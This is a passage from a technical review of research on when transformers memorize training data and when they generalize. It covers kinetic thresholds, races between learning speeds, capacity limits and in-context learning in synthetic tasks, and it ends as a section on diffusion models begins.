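There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible problems, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole matrix is right. So and colleagues trained transformers with three to six layers on ten dataset sizes from 200 to 100,000, usually with five runs at each. Each run lasted up to 50,000 steps, with batches of 160 and λ = 0.1. They recorded when accuracy on unseen problems first reached 98 per cent.

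As the dataset grew, the number of steps needed to generalize fell to a minimum at an intermediate size and then rose again. On the largest datasets, training and test accuracy improved almost together, but both took longer to reach 98 per cent. The size at which the minimum occurred varied with the depth of the network. The step counts are averages over only the runs that reached 98 per cent, so the exact position of the minimum also depends on how many runs succeeded at each size.

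The slowdown at large sizes persisted in networks with eight layers, with batches of 80 and 320, and with weaker weight decay, although few runs without weight decay reached high accuracy on the smaller datasets. It also appeared when networks computed the edit distance between two strings, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other. Three-digit multiplication showed no slowdown with up to 500,000 examples. Four-digit multiplication did show one on larger datasets when the network had to write out the intermediate products.

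So and colleagues propose two reasons for the slowdown. One is that it gets harder to fit whatever the network's partly learned rule does not yet explain. To examine this, they ended each answer with four random binary digits, which the network could only memorize. On small datasets, the network learned the matrices and the random digits at a similar pace. On larger datasets, it learned the matrices first, even though they are much longer, and the random digits took more steps to learn as the dataset grew.

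A partly learned rule can also make the training data easier to fit. Near the dataset size at which some generalization first appeared, adding examples reduced the number of steps needed to reach 98 per cent training accuracy. The network could use the partial rule on many of the examples and had fewer left to memorize.

The other proposed reason is that small samples contain accidental patterns that help a network get started. To test this, So and colleagues used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The network was given a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the starting cells are random, knowing only one neighbour provides no information about the answer, so the network has no simpler pattern to learn first. In Rule 110, a single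 cell provides about 0.05 bits of information about the answer.

With Rule 110, more data shortened the time to generalize until it levelled off, but with Rule 90, the largest datasets lengthened it. In a small random sample, some single cells happen to predict the answer slightly better than chance, and these correlations fade as the sample grows.

So and colleagues then created such correlations deliberately by training networks on Rule 90 rows with 13 to 15 ones out of 20. With large datasets of these rows, the networks reached 98 per cent accuracy on ordinary random rows in substantially fewer steps than networks trained on ordinary rows. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, removing the single-cell correlations from the first update made networks slower, on average, to fit the training data. That comparison did not measure generalization, and removing the correlations also changed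 other properties of the inputs. This explanation remains a conjecture for the original task because So and colleagues have not measured comparable patterns in the alignment matrices.

### Steps, epochs and what the crossover requires

| Study | Task | Unit of time | Effect of more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Permutation table | Steps, batches of up to 512 | Much faster generalization |
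| Liu and colleagues | Addition of 0 to 9 | Steps | Faster above the critical size |
| Levi and colleagues | Linear regression | Steps, equal to epochs | Faster once D exceeds d |
| Beck and colleagues | Linear classification | Steps, equal to epochs | Shorter delay above D = 2d |
| Xu and colleagues | Regression with weight decay | Steps, equal to epochs | Almost no change |
| Zhu and colleagues | Addition modulo 113 | Steps, equal to epochs | Faster above the critical size |
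| Zhu and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Steps, batches of 128 | Little change above the critical size |
| So and colleagues | Alignment matrices | Steps, batches of 160 | Faster at first, then slower |

At a fixed batch size, a larger dataset has more steps per epoch, so generalization time can rise in steps but fall in epochs. So and colleagues found that with the alignment matrices, generalizing took fewer passes through the data on larger datasets, even where it took more steps. The generalization time given by Song and Ye's law falls by 9 per cent in epochs between primes 113 and 139 but rises by about a third in steps.

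All of these results fit the assumption that more data never slow down generalization if time is measured in epochs, but the results for the alignment matrices don't if it is measured in steps. A crossover based on learning speed only requires memorization to slow down by a larger factor than generalization as the dataset grows, whether both times are in steps or in epochs. The random digits suggest that this weaker condition can hold even for the alignment matrices, since on larger datasets the networks memorized the digits later than they learned the matrices.

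## The threshold set by a race between two learning speeds

In Nguyen and Reddy's in-context task, the time a network takes to memorize the labels depends on the size of the dataset, but the time it takes to learn to copy the right label from the context does not, as long as memorization does not interfere. This difference makes it possible to derive a formula for K*, the number of items at the kinetic threshold.

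### The task and the network

Each of the K items is a list of 63 random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The N = 100 labelled items in a training sequence always include the one the network has to label at the end.

Nguyen and Reddy used a transformer with a single attention layer, which lets the final item collect information from the other positions, followed by a three-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes the result. Networks trained with K well below 10,000 had memorized the labels but could not answer sequences of new items. The reverse was true with K well above 10,000, and the change was sharp.

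The threshold may be set by the MLP's limited capacity or by a race between two learning speeds. To examine the second explanation, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that they could solve.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that the memorizing and generalizing circuits work independently and that the network adds their logits. Since there are only two labels, one number z is enough to express the answer. The probability of the label +1 is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and

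z = z_MLP + z_attention.

The MLP receives only the final item, so it can contribute only by memorizing. The attention layer supplies only information from the context.

The second assumption is that two adjustable numbers, β and w, describe the whole in-context circuit. β sets how strongly the final item attends to similar items. The attention layer averages the N labels, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by w, which sets how strongly those labels affect the answer.

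Random items with many components are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model treats the final item as similar to its own copy and to nothing else. The copy then receives the share

e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

of the attention, and the other items split the rest equally. With N = 100, this share is 1 per cent at β = 0, 50 per cent at β = 4.6 and 99 per cent at β = 9.2. To solve the task from the context, the network needs both a large β, to find the right label, and a large w, to act on it. Both start close to zero.

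The model also assumes that K is much larger than N, so the context rarely contains a second copy. At K = 10,000 and N = 100, about 1 per cent of sequences contain one. Nguyen and Reddy did not derive the model from the full transformer, but when they trained it, the model showed the same sharp threshold and sudden onset of in-context learning.

### How the in-context circuit grows

Early in training, the attention layer has little effect on the answer, and the average loss is approximately

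loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c₁/N)(e^β w − c₂w²/2).

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2, when the MLP is guessing, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorizes the dataset. The e^β w term is the benefit of reading the context, because the copy receives roughly e^β/N of the attention and its label always gives the right answer. The w² term is the harm done by noise from the other labels. Its coefficient c₂ rises from 1/2 towards 1 during memorization.

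Gradient descent changes each number at a rate given by the slope of the loss:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

Time t is proportional to the number of training steps, but the theory does not fix the constant of proportionality.

Both equations contain the factor c₁/N. The 1/N arises because N labels initially receive almost equal attention and only one of them is useful. The c₁ arises because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability still on the wrong label. Once the MLP has reduced that probability from an average of 50 per cent to 1 per cent, β and w grow at one fiftieth of their original speed. Memorization therefore slows the in-context circuit's learning by shrinking its gradient, even though the two circuits share no weights in this model and do not compete for capacity.

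Until the in-context circuit forms, the MLP's memorization affects how the attention layer learns, with little effect in the other direction. The attention term changes the loss by an amount of order 1/N, so the MLP memorizes almost as if the attention layer were absent.

### The time to learn from the context

The simplest case is a dataset so large that the MLP cannot memorize any noticeable part of it. Then c₁ stays at 1/2. Suppose also that w starts at 0 and β at β₀, and ignore the term c₂w, which is small at first. Dividing the second growth equation by the first gives dβ/dw = w, so

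β = β₀ + w²/2.

Putting this into the equation for w gives

dw/dt = (1/2N) e^(β₀) e^(w²/2).

The time needed for w to become large is therefore

t_ICL ≈ 2N e^(−β₀) ∫ e^(−w²/2) dw = N√(2π) e^(−β₀),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and equals √(π/2). For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 250 units of time. Solving the equations numerically with the neglected term included makes the time about a tenth longer, but it remains proportional to N.

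The same solution explains why in-context learning appears suddenly. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, it gives the following values.

| w | β | Share of t_ICL elapsed | Attention on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 68% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 95% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 99.7% | 48% |

For the first two thirds of the time, the final item pays hardly more attention to its copy than to any other item. A larger w makes β grow faster and a larger β makes w grow faster, so most of the change happens in the last few per cent. (The last row is only rough, because the approximation requires e^β to be much smaller than N.)

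### The total memorization time

With a finite dataset, c₁ falls during training and the in-context circuit slows down. A step taken when c₁ = 1/4, for example, advances the circuit only half as far as a step at the start. The progress made by time t is equivalent to

I_K(t) = 2 ∫ c₁ dt′

units at full speed, where the integral runs from 0 to t. The circuit forms when I_K(t) reaches t_ICL.

If the MLP eventually memorizes everything, I_K(t) levels off at a final value, I_K(∞), which is the total memorization time. An MLP that performed at chance for 1,000 units of time and then immediately fit every label would have an I_K(∞) of 1,000. Song and Ye's memorization time ends when training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, whereas I_K(∞) counts the remaining error throughout training.

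The network learns to use the context only if

t_ICL < I_K(∞).

Otherwise the MLP removes almost all of the gradient before the in-context circuit has formed.

The same condition also covers the capacity threshold. If the MLP cannot store all K labels, c₁ never reaches zero and I_K(∞) is infinite, so the network always learns to use the context eventually. The same can happen even when the MLP has enough capacity, if some items are so rare that the MLP does not memorize them and they dominate the loss.

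To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP on its own, without an attention layer, on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items. I_K(∞) was finite throughout this range, which includes the observed threshold of about 10,000. It followed the power law

I_K(∞) ∝ K^0.7.

Doubling the number of items therefore multiplies the total memorization time by about 1.6, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the time by five.

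### The formula for the threshold

At the kinetic threshold the two times are equal, so K*^0.7 is proportional to N e^(−β₀), and

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7).

The exponent 1/0.7 is about 1.43. The formula does not include the constant of proportionality, so predicting the other thresholds requires measuring one first.

Suppose the threshold K* is 10,000 items at a context length of N = 100. Doubling N to 200 doubles t_ICL, because the useful label is now one among 200. At the new threshold, memorization must also take twice as long, which requires 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7 times as many items, so K* rises to about 27,000. At N = 50, K* falls to about 3,700.

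The threshold also depends on the starting value β₀. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 for a network with β₀ = 0. Starting at β₀ = 0.1 shortens t_ICL by about 10 per cent and lowers K* to about 8,700. Starting at β₀ = −0.1 raises K* to about 11,500. On a dataset of 10,000 items, the network that starts at 0.1 therefore generalizes and the one that starts at −0.1 memorizes. At the start of training, attention to the copy is 1.1 per cent in the first network and 0.9 per cent in the second.

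The model also predicts that, near the threshold, a network either generalizes fairly early or not at all. Assume for illustration that c₁ decays exponentially, so that I_K(t) = T(1 − e^(−t/T)), where T is the total memorization time. The in-context circuit then forms at 0.7T if t_ICL is 50 per cent of T, at 2.3T if it is 90 per cent, and at 4.6T if it is 99 per cent. Above 100 per cent, the circuit never forms. A very late onset requires t_ICL to lie in a narrow band just below T, and few random starting points put it there.

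Away from the threshold, random variation in β₀ produces a long tail of slow runs. If β₀ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a network whose β₀ is two standard deviations below the mean takes 2.7 times the median time, while one equally far above takes 0.37 times the median. For strongly negative β₀, t_ICL grows even more steeply, as e^(−2β₀).

### Tests on the full transformer

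Nguyen and Reddy then tested these predictions on the original one-layer transformer, which does not have the two assumptions built in.

They first measured K* at several context lengths by training networks on datasets of different sizes and fitting a smooth step to the accuracy on new items. K* grew as N^1.41, compared with the predicted N^1.43. This is the most demanding of the tests because the prediction combines a memorization law measured on an isolated MLP with a generalization time calculated from the growth equations, neither of which used the measured thresholds.

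To measure t_ICL without memorization, they drew a new dataset at every training step and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95 per cent. Across roughly 100 random seeds at each context length, the median time grew linearly with N, and the times had the predicted long tail. A two-layer transformer showed the same linear growth on the same task.

Near the threshold, at K = 9,666, they trained about 250 networks that differed only in their seeds. Some learned to use the context relatively early, others still had not when training ended after about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between. Gibson and colleagues found the same split with Markov chains. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains, close to the lower threshold K₁*, and the generalizing circuit either formed early or had still not formed after 50,000 steps.

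A split between two outcomes is weaker evidence for a race than the exponent is, because such splits also occur in other settings. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that transformers trained on addition with different seeds fall into two groups, one that solves longer problems well and one that solves them poorly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. The ability to do a simple repetition task appeared at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning the right attention patterns, not to competition with memorization.

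### Contexts with balanced labels

Another test concerned the makeup of the context. In the standard task the labels are random, so a context of 100 items usually has somewhat more of one label than the other. The final item is one of the 100, so its label is slightly more likely to be the more common one. A network that attends equally to every item can already use this small bias, which pushes w up from the start and leads to the in-context solution.

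If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the average label is always zero and the bias disappears. Leaving out the small noise term, the growth equations become

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − 1)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

When w = β = 0, neither changes. Close to this point, e^β − 1 is approximately β, and adding the two equations shows that the sum w + β changes at a rate proportional to its value. Both w and β therefore take on the sign of the initial sum, and if that sign is positive, the network learns to copy the right label.

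A negative β makes the final item attend less to its copy than to the other 99 items. Those items have one fewer correct label than incorrect labels, so their average leans slightly toward the wrong answer, and the negative w reverses it. This lowers the training loss a little but moves the model away from the in-context solution.

The full transformer behaved as predicted. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks at each K with balanced contexts and counted those that exceeded 75 per cent accuracy on new items. Far fewer did so than with ordinary contexts, and the threshold moved to a much larger K. Even at K = 31,336, many networks never learned to use the context, and some settled at intermediate accuracies that did not occur in the standard task. The kinetic threshold therefore depends on whether the contexts are balanced, even though balancing them changes neither the number of labels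 to memorize nor the rule.

### Where the exponent 0.7 comes from

Nguyen and Reddy got the 0.7 in the formula by fitting the power law to measurements of their own MLP, because they knew of no theory that predicts how an MLP's error falls with training time and dataset size. A different architecture or kind of data could have a different exponent, which would change the exponent for K*.

An exponent below 1 means that each item needs fewer presentations when the dataset is larger. At a fixed batch size, presentations per item fall as K^(−0.3), so they halve when K grows tenfold. Attri and Guth found a similar decline in image networks. It also occurred when they replaced the pictures with random pixels, so it does not require the inputs to have anything in common. They did not identify the cause.

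Their results also suggest caution about extending the power law. In their fit for randomly labeled pictures, the number of training steps grows roughly as D^0.6 near 3,000 pictures and almost in proportion to D near 50,000. Over a limited range, a curve like this can resemble a single power law. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1 for the onset of memorization in diffusion models and GPT-style transformers. With an exponent of 1, K* would grow in proportion to N, and doubling the context would raise K* from 10,000 to 20,000 instead of 27,000.

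An exponent below 1 may arise because memorizing makes a network better at memorizing. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. The networks memorized the rarer sequences later in training but needed fewer presentations of each. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 steps, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time.

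It is unclear whether this effect accounts for the K^0.7 law. Nguyen and colleagues trace the effect partly to attention heads that learn to pass information about a sequence to the MLP in a convenient form, and the isolated MLP had no attention heads. They also report an exponent of about 0.7 for their 12-layer networks, but it describes a different quantity, how the number of presentations falls with a sequence's frequency rank. There is also still no theory that derives their exponents.

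### A threshold derived from the amount of data

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives a threshold in task diversity without fitting an exponent, but for a different kind of race. Its tasks are K topics, each a fixed set of probabilities for V symbols. Each document consists of symbols drawn independently from one topic. As with Markov chains, a network can either store all K topics or estimate the probabilities from the symbols it has seen so far in the document.

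Storing the topics means learning about KV numbers, and the resulting error in the average loss is about KV divided by twice the number of training symbols. The in-context rule is simpler. It adds 1 to the count of each symbol and converts the counts into probabilities. A network that has to learn this conversion from data needs to estimate about V² numbers, however many topics there are. The rule becomes worthwhile once the error from estimating them is smaller than G, the average reduction in loss that the rule provides. The in-context solution therefore comes first if

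K ≫ V/(2G).

One-layer transformers followed this theory closely. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss against the number of training symbols divided by KV, the curves for different numbers of topics and symbols coincided.

The race here is measured in training data rather than training steps. The comparison uses a separate network trained on each amount of data, keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. Estimating a topic takes many symbols, so the data limit how early a network can store it. A random label, by contrast, is fully known after a single presentation. Memorizing it takes longer only because training changes the weights slowly, and the amount of information in the data cannot explain how that time grows with K.

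### Context length in other networks

The linear growth of t_ICL with N also depends on the task. In the sequences of Nguyen and Reddy, an item and its label share a position, so one attention layer can find the item and read the label. In ordinary text, the answer usually comes after its item. A transformer then needs an induction head, a circuit in which one attention layer links each symbol to the one before it and a second layer uses these links to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

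Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified two-layer transformer where each label follows its item, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length N. If memorization still followed the K^0.7 law, doubling N would raise the kinetic threshold about sevenfold. For Markov chains, however, Gibson and colleagues derived a time proportional to N/log N when the network predicts only the last symbol, and their simulations matched this result.

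In language-model training, the relationship can reverse. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads form earlier with longer contexts. Longer contexts make the right earlier symbol harder to find, but they also supply more symbols per training step and more repeated pairs to learn from. Longer sequences don't bring this offsetting benefit in Nguyen and Reddy's task, because each sequence has exactly one question, whatever its length. Their formula describes a one-layer network on a synthetic task, and its exponents do not carry over directly to language models.

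### Circuits that share parts

The independence assumption can also fail. In the minimal model, memorization affects the in-context circuit only by reducing its gradient, so in-context learning should be fastest when there is nothing to memorize. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the opposite is true.

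They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence shows two labelled characters and then a third from the same class as one of them. Since each class has a fixed label, the network can either learn from the context or memorize the labels. The memorizing solution that developed was a hybrid in which the network recalled the third character's stored label but could give it as the answer only if that label also appeared in the context.

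With these data, in-context learning appeared quickly. Singh and colleagues then reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, which left nothing to memorize, and the network stayed on a long plateau. Memorizing had helped in-context learning develop because both solutions use the second attention layer to copy a label from the context to the output. When the researchers gave the network a second layer from one that had ended up with the memorizing solution, in-context learning developed quickly even with the reassigned labels. A second layer from a network trained only on sequences that required memorizing also helped, but only if it came from the middle of training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences.

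Speed still mattered in these experiments. When Singh and colleagues let a network fully develop the memorizing solution and then switched to the ordinary data, it no longer learned from the context. This fits the idea that a finished memorizing circuit leaves too little gradient for the generalizing one. But if the circuits share parts, memorizing may also help build the generalizing circuit, so the generalization time cannot be measured separately by removing everything there is to memorize, as Nguyen and Reddy did. A formula for the threshold would then need a generalization time that depends on both the reduced gradient and the help from memorizing.

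## Experiments that separate a race from a limit on capacity

Limited capacity is a simpler possible explanation for the switch from memorizing to generalizing than a race between two learning speeds. A network with a fixed number of weights can store only so much, so it may generalize at high task diversity (K) because it has no room left to memorize. Both explanations predict memorizing at low K and generalizing at high K, so finding a threshold does not show which is correct. Nguyen and Reddy ruled out the capacity explanation for their own network, but not for others.

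### A threshold in regression tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example of such a threshold. Each of the K tasks is a list of eight random weights. A training sequence contains 16 inputs of eight numbers each, and the correct answer for an input is the weighted sum of its numbers plus noise. The transformer predicts each answer from the examples before it.

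The best memorizing and generalizing predictions for this problem have exact formulas. The memorizing predictor averages the K stored tasks, counting those that fit the examples best most heavily. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the examples and allows for any task in the distribution.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, and with more tasks it gradually approached ridge regression. To find a sharper threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept K fixed and trained on more sequences. The extra training moved the network towards the memorizing predictor below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss there too. In an eight-layer transformer, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

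To check whether the networks above the threshold had trained too briefly, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, four-layer transformer for 2 million steps, four times as long as before. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. For most values of K up to 1,024, this network came closest to ridge regression at a step proportional to K^0.47 and then drifted towards memorizing. With more than 1,024 tasks, the drift had not begun when training ended, although under the power law it should start only about 40 per cent later with each doubling of K. However, the learning rate decayed during each run, which may have suppressed a late drift.

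Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. This suggests that capacity matters in small networks, but a larger network may also memorize faster, so the result is also consistent with a race. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network stores all the tasks imprecisely. They blurred the stored tasks in the memorizing predictor, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still outperformed this predictor. Imprecise storage therefore does not explain the generalization, although limited capacity could still lead a network to a different solution.

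If a network trained on K tasks first generalizes and later memorizes all K, it had enough capacity to memorize them, so a capacity limit cannot explain why it generalized first. Researchers can also change how fast one solution develops without changing what the network can represent. This should move the threshold between memorizing and generalizing if a race sets it, but not if capacity does.

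### Two circuits for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues made both kinds of observation and found evidence for each explanation at different values of K. Each of their Markov chains has ten symbols and is defined by a 10 × 10 table of randomly drawn transition probabilities. They trained two-layer transformers, with attention and an MLP in each layer, on sequences of up to 256 symbols.

At first, every network predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has occurred so far. A network trained on many chains then abruptly forms an induction head, which also works for new chains. A network trained on few chains instead learns to recognize which chain produced the sequence, initially from symbol frequencies and later also from pairs of neighbouring symbols.

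In the mature memorizing circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second attention layer averages these codes into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by inserting the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was processing another's. The network then predicted according to the chain that the task vector came from.

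### Moving the lower threshold

Gibson and colleagues counted a network as generalizing if its induction head passed a set strength within 10,000 training steps. By this measure, the lower threshold K₁* was about 94 chains. Networks trained on somewhat more chains than this first generalized and later memorized, so they had enough capacity for the memorizing solution.

A rough count also suggests that the network had ample capacity. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, because each of its ten lists of ten probabilities must add up to 1. At K = 94, the network would have to store about 8,500 of these probabilities, and it has roughly 91,000 weights, based on the dimensions Gibson and colleagues give.

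Gibson and colleagues first slowed only the generalizing circuit. This circuit, an induction head, needs the first attention layer to attend to the previous symbol, while the early memorizing circuit uses only symbol frequencies. They cut the gradient through this attention to a tenth of its normal size and trained ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled, to about 190 chains.

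This is strong evidence for a race because the change affects only the weight updates. Any given setting of the weights still produces the same outputs and loss, so the network can store as many chains as before. If a limit on capacity set the threshold, the threshold would not have moved.

A third possible explanation is that the network learns whichever solution predicts better. When there are many chains, symbol frequencies are a poor guide to which one is in use, so the early memorizing solution has a higher loss at larger K. Calculations by Gibson and colleagues show that this loss eventually rises above that of the induction head. But slowing the gradient moved the threshold without changing either solution's loss, so a preference for the better predictor cannot alone explain the shift.

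The threshold moved by much less than a factor of ten, probably because the intervention slowed only one part of the induction head. The second layer also has to learn to match the current symbol with its earlier occurrences. In a simplified model of the circuit, this second part develops faster and largely determines when the whole head forms.

In the second intervention, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorization by giving the second MLP a learned code for the chain that had produced each sequence, so the network no longer had to identify the chain. The threshold rose about tenfold, to roughly 940 chains. Memorization became faster at small K, while the time to form an induction head at large K did not change. A similar check showed that the first intervention delayed the induction head without affecting memorization.

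The second result shows that the speed of memorizing also matters, and that memorizing is slow in large part because the network has to recognize the chain. But this result would be weaker evidence on its own. The codes add weights to the network and remove the errors caused by identifying chains by symbol frequencies, so a capacity explanation would also predict a higher threshold.

Gibson and colleagues explain the competition by treating the network's prediction as a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions. The circuit that currently predicts better gains weight and, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, reduces the other's gradient. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore win even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

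### The upper threshold

Gibson and colleagues also measured how long networks above K₁* took to switch from generalizing to memorizing. They started the clock when the induction head formed and stopped it when the training loss fell below that of the ideal generalizing predictor, which is impossible without some memorization. The median waiting time across four networks at each K followed

waiting time ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−2),

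with a linear offset and K₂* ≈ 7,000. According to this law, the waiting time becomes infinite at K₂*, and with more chains the network generalizes permanently.

A second estimate came from counting the chains each network had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the network's loss on its sequences was more than 0.001 below that of the ideal generalizing predictor. This margin was about the size of the random variation in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains. The memorized share rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and Gibson and colleagues fitted the curves to estimate where they would level off. Beyond about 256 chains, the estimated final share was below 100 per cent and fell as K grew. A linear extrapolation reached zero at about 5,000 chains, roughly in line with the first estimate.

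These results imply that the network can memorize all the chains only when their number is well below K₂*. This capacity threshold would be near 256 chains if the estimated final shares are right. K₂* is the higher point at which memorizing stops lowering the training loss below what the general rule achieves. Between the two, the network can still lower its training loss by memorizing some of the chains.

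A network with room for exactly 1,000 chains would memorize 20 per cent of 5,000 chains and 10 per cent of 10,000, and the share would never reach zero. If the share really does fall to zero, a fixed capacity can't fully explain this, and extra chains must also make the others harder to store or retrieve.

To find the source of the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the memorizing circuit. One MLP encodes neighbouring pairs, their average forms the task vector, and a second MLP decodes it. This model cannot form an induction head. They searched for the largest K at which its training loss still beat the ideal generalizing predictor:

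- Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed this K.
- Enlarging the task vector raised it roughly exponentially, as long as the vector had fewer than about 100 components.
- Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it about tenfold.

The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right probabilities, rather than identifying the chain. This supports a limit on capacity, but the runs lasted at most 400,000 steps, and changing the decoder's depth can also change how fast it learns. The minimal model also does not reproduce the threshold's value. With one hidden layer in the decoder, as in the full transformer, its limit was only around 100 chains.

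The number of weights is more consistent with a capacity limit at the upper threshold than at the lower one. At K = 7,000, there are about 630,000 free probabilities, or seven per weight. This comparison is only approximate, because a network can benefit from storing probabilities imprecisely.

Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in image-generating diffusion models. Other researchers have found that these models begin to generalize early in training and memorize later, at a time that depends on dataset size. They also found a separate, model-dependent threshold beyond which even long training does not lead to overfitting.

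### What an extrapolated waiting time can establish

No finite training run can show that a waiting time is infinite. The evidence for K₂* comes from runs that did switch to memorizing, and a law with a limit can look much like one without a limit until K is close to that limit. The following table compares the fitted law, leaving out its offset, with a hypothetical waiting time proportional to K, where both are set to 1 at K = 1,000.

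| Chains, K | Waiting time ∝ (7,000 − K)^(−2) | Waiting time ∝ K |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 6 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 6.9 |

The two laws differ greatly only near the supposed limit, where the runs would take longest. The estimate from memorized chains provides some independent support, but it requires extrapolating in both training time and K. Gibson and colleagues therefore present K₂* as a hypothesis.

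In one task used by Wurgaft and colleagues, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of K urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. Even at high task diversity, the network slowly drifted towards memorizing, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that longer training only brought such networks closer to the general rule. Some networks that seem to generalize permanently may therefore be memorizing very slowly.

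Wurgaft and colleagues also note that the waiting time could approach infinity even without a limit on storage, if there are so many tasks that memorizing and generalizing give nearly the same predictions. This objection is probably weaker for the Markov chains. An urn with eight types of ball has only seven free proportions, so a large collection of urns contains many similar ones. A chain has 90 free probabilities, so thousands of random chains can still differ widely. Gibson and colleagues calculated that the loss of the ideal memorizing predictor changes little over a broad range of K.

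A solvable model with a known capacity limit makes the form of the waiting-time law more plausible. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) studied in-context regression with linear attention, a simplified form of attention whose training they could calculate exactly. Each training sequence has its own task, so K counts both sequences and tasks. In the simplest version, the network has d² adjustable weights, where d is the number of components in each input, and can fit up to about d² sequences exactly.

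As in linear regression, the errors shrink along independent directions at rates set by eigenvalues. With K = αd² sequences, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue in a large network is, in rescaled units,

(1 − √α)²/α.

Just below α = 1, this is approximately (1 − α)²/4. The time to fit the last part of the training data is inversely proportional to this value, so the time grows as (d² − K)^(−2). Gibson and colleagues fitted the same exponent to their waiting times. The match could be a coincidence, because the linear model has no separate circuits and no switch from generalizing to memorizing, but the model shows that a real limit on what a network can fit can produce such a law.

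The same model shows why learning time in a finite network can become very long without becoming infinite. In simulations at K = d², Bai and Huang found a smallest nonzero eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁷, so learning in that direction would be very slow but would not take forever. A more direct test of K₂* would start networks from a memorizing solution and then train them on more than 7,000 chains. If they could not keep that solution, slow learning alone would not explain the limit.

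### A threshold that needs neither a race nor a full memory

A threshold can also arise because the training tasks do not contain enough information about the rule. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the fully trained weights of a linear attention model directly, without modeling the course of training. They still found a transition from memorizing to generalizing as the number of distinct training tasks, K, increased, so a race cannot be its cause.

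*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places this transition at K = d, where the number of tasks equals the number of input components. The paper also finds the transition when the training tasks have more structure, regardless of the test tasks. A likely reason is that fewer than d task vectors leave some directions that no training task covers. The network then lacks the evidence to learn a rule for every task, regardless of its capacity.

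Lu and colleagues set out to explain the findings of Raventós and colleagues, and their theory matches how the threshold changes with d. In the regression experiments, the threshold grew in proportion to d, from roughly 16,000 tasks for inputs with 8 components to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. But it was always about 2,000 times as large as d, so networks just below it had seen tasks in every direction many times over. Missing directions therefore cannot explain why these networks still moved towards memorizing. Because Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold by whether further training moves the network towards memorizing or generalizing, it resembles K₂* more than K₁*.

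## When generalization comes first and memorization follows

When memorizing takes long enough, a network generalizes first and memorizes only after much more training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, where transformers learned to classify items from the context, then gradually lost the ability as training continued. Later studies found that the switch to memorizing generally comes later when there is more to memorize, but they differ on how steeply the training time before the switch grows.

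### Copied faces

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this by predicting the random noise added to training images. If the network minimized its training loss exactly, generation would always end at one of the training images. A network that generalizes has learned a smoother way of removing noise, which hardly depends on which images were in the training set, and it produces new images.

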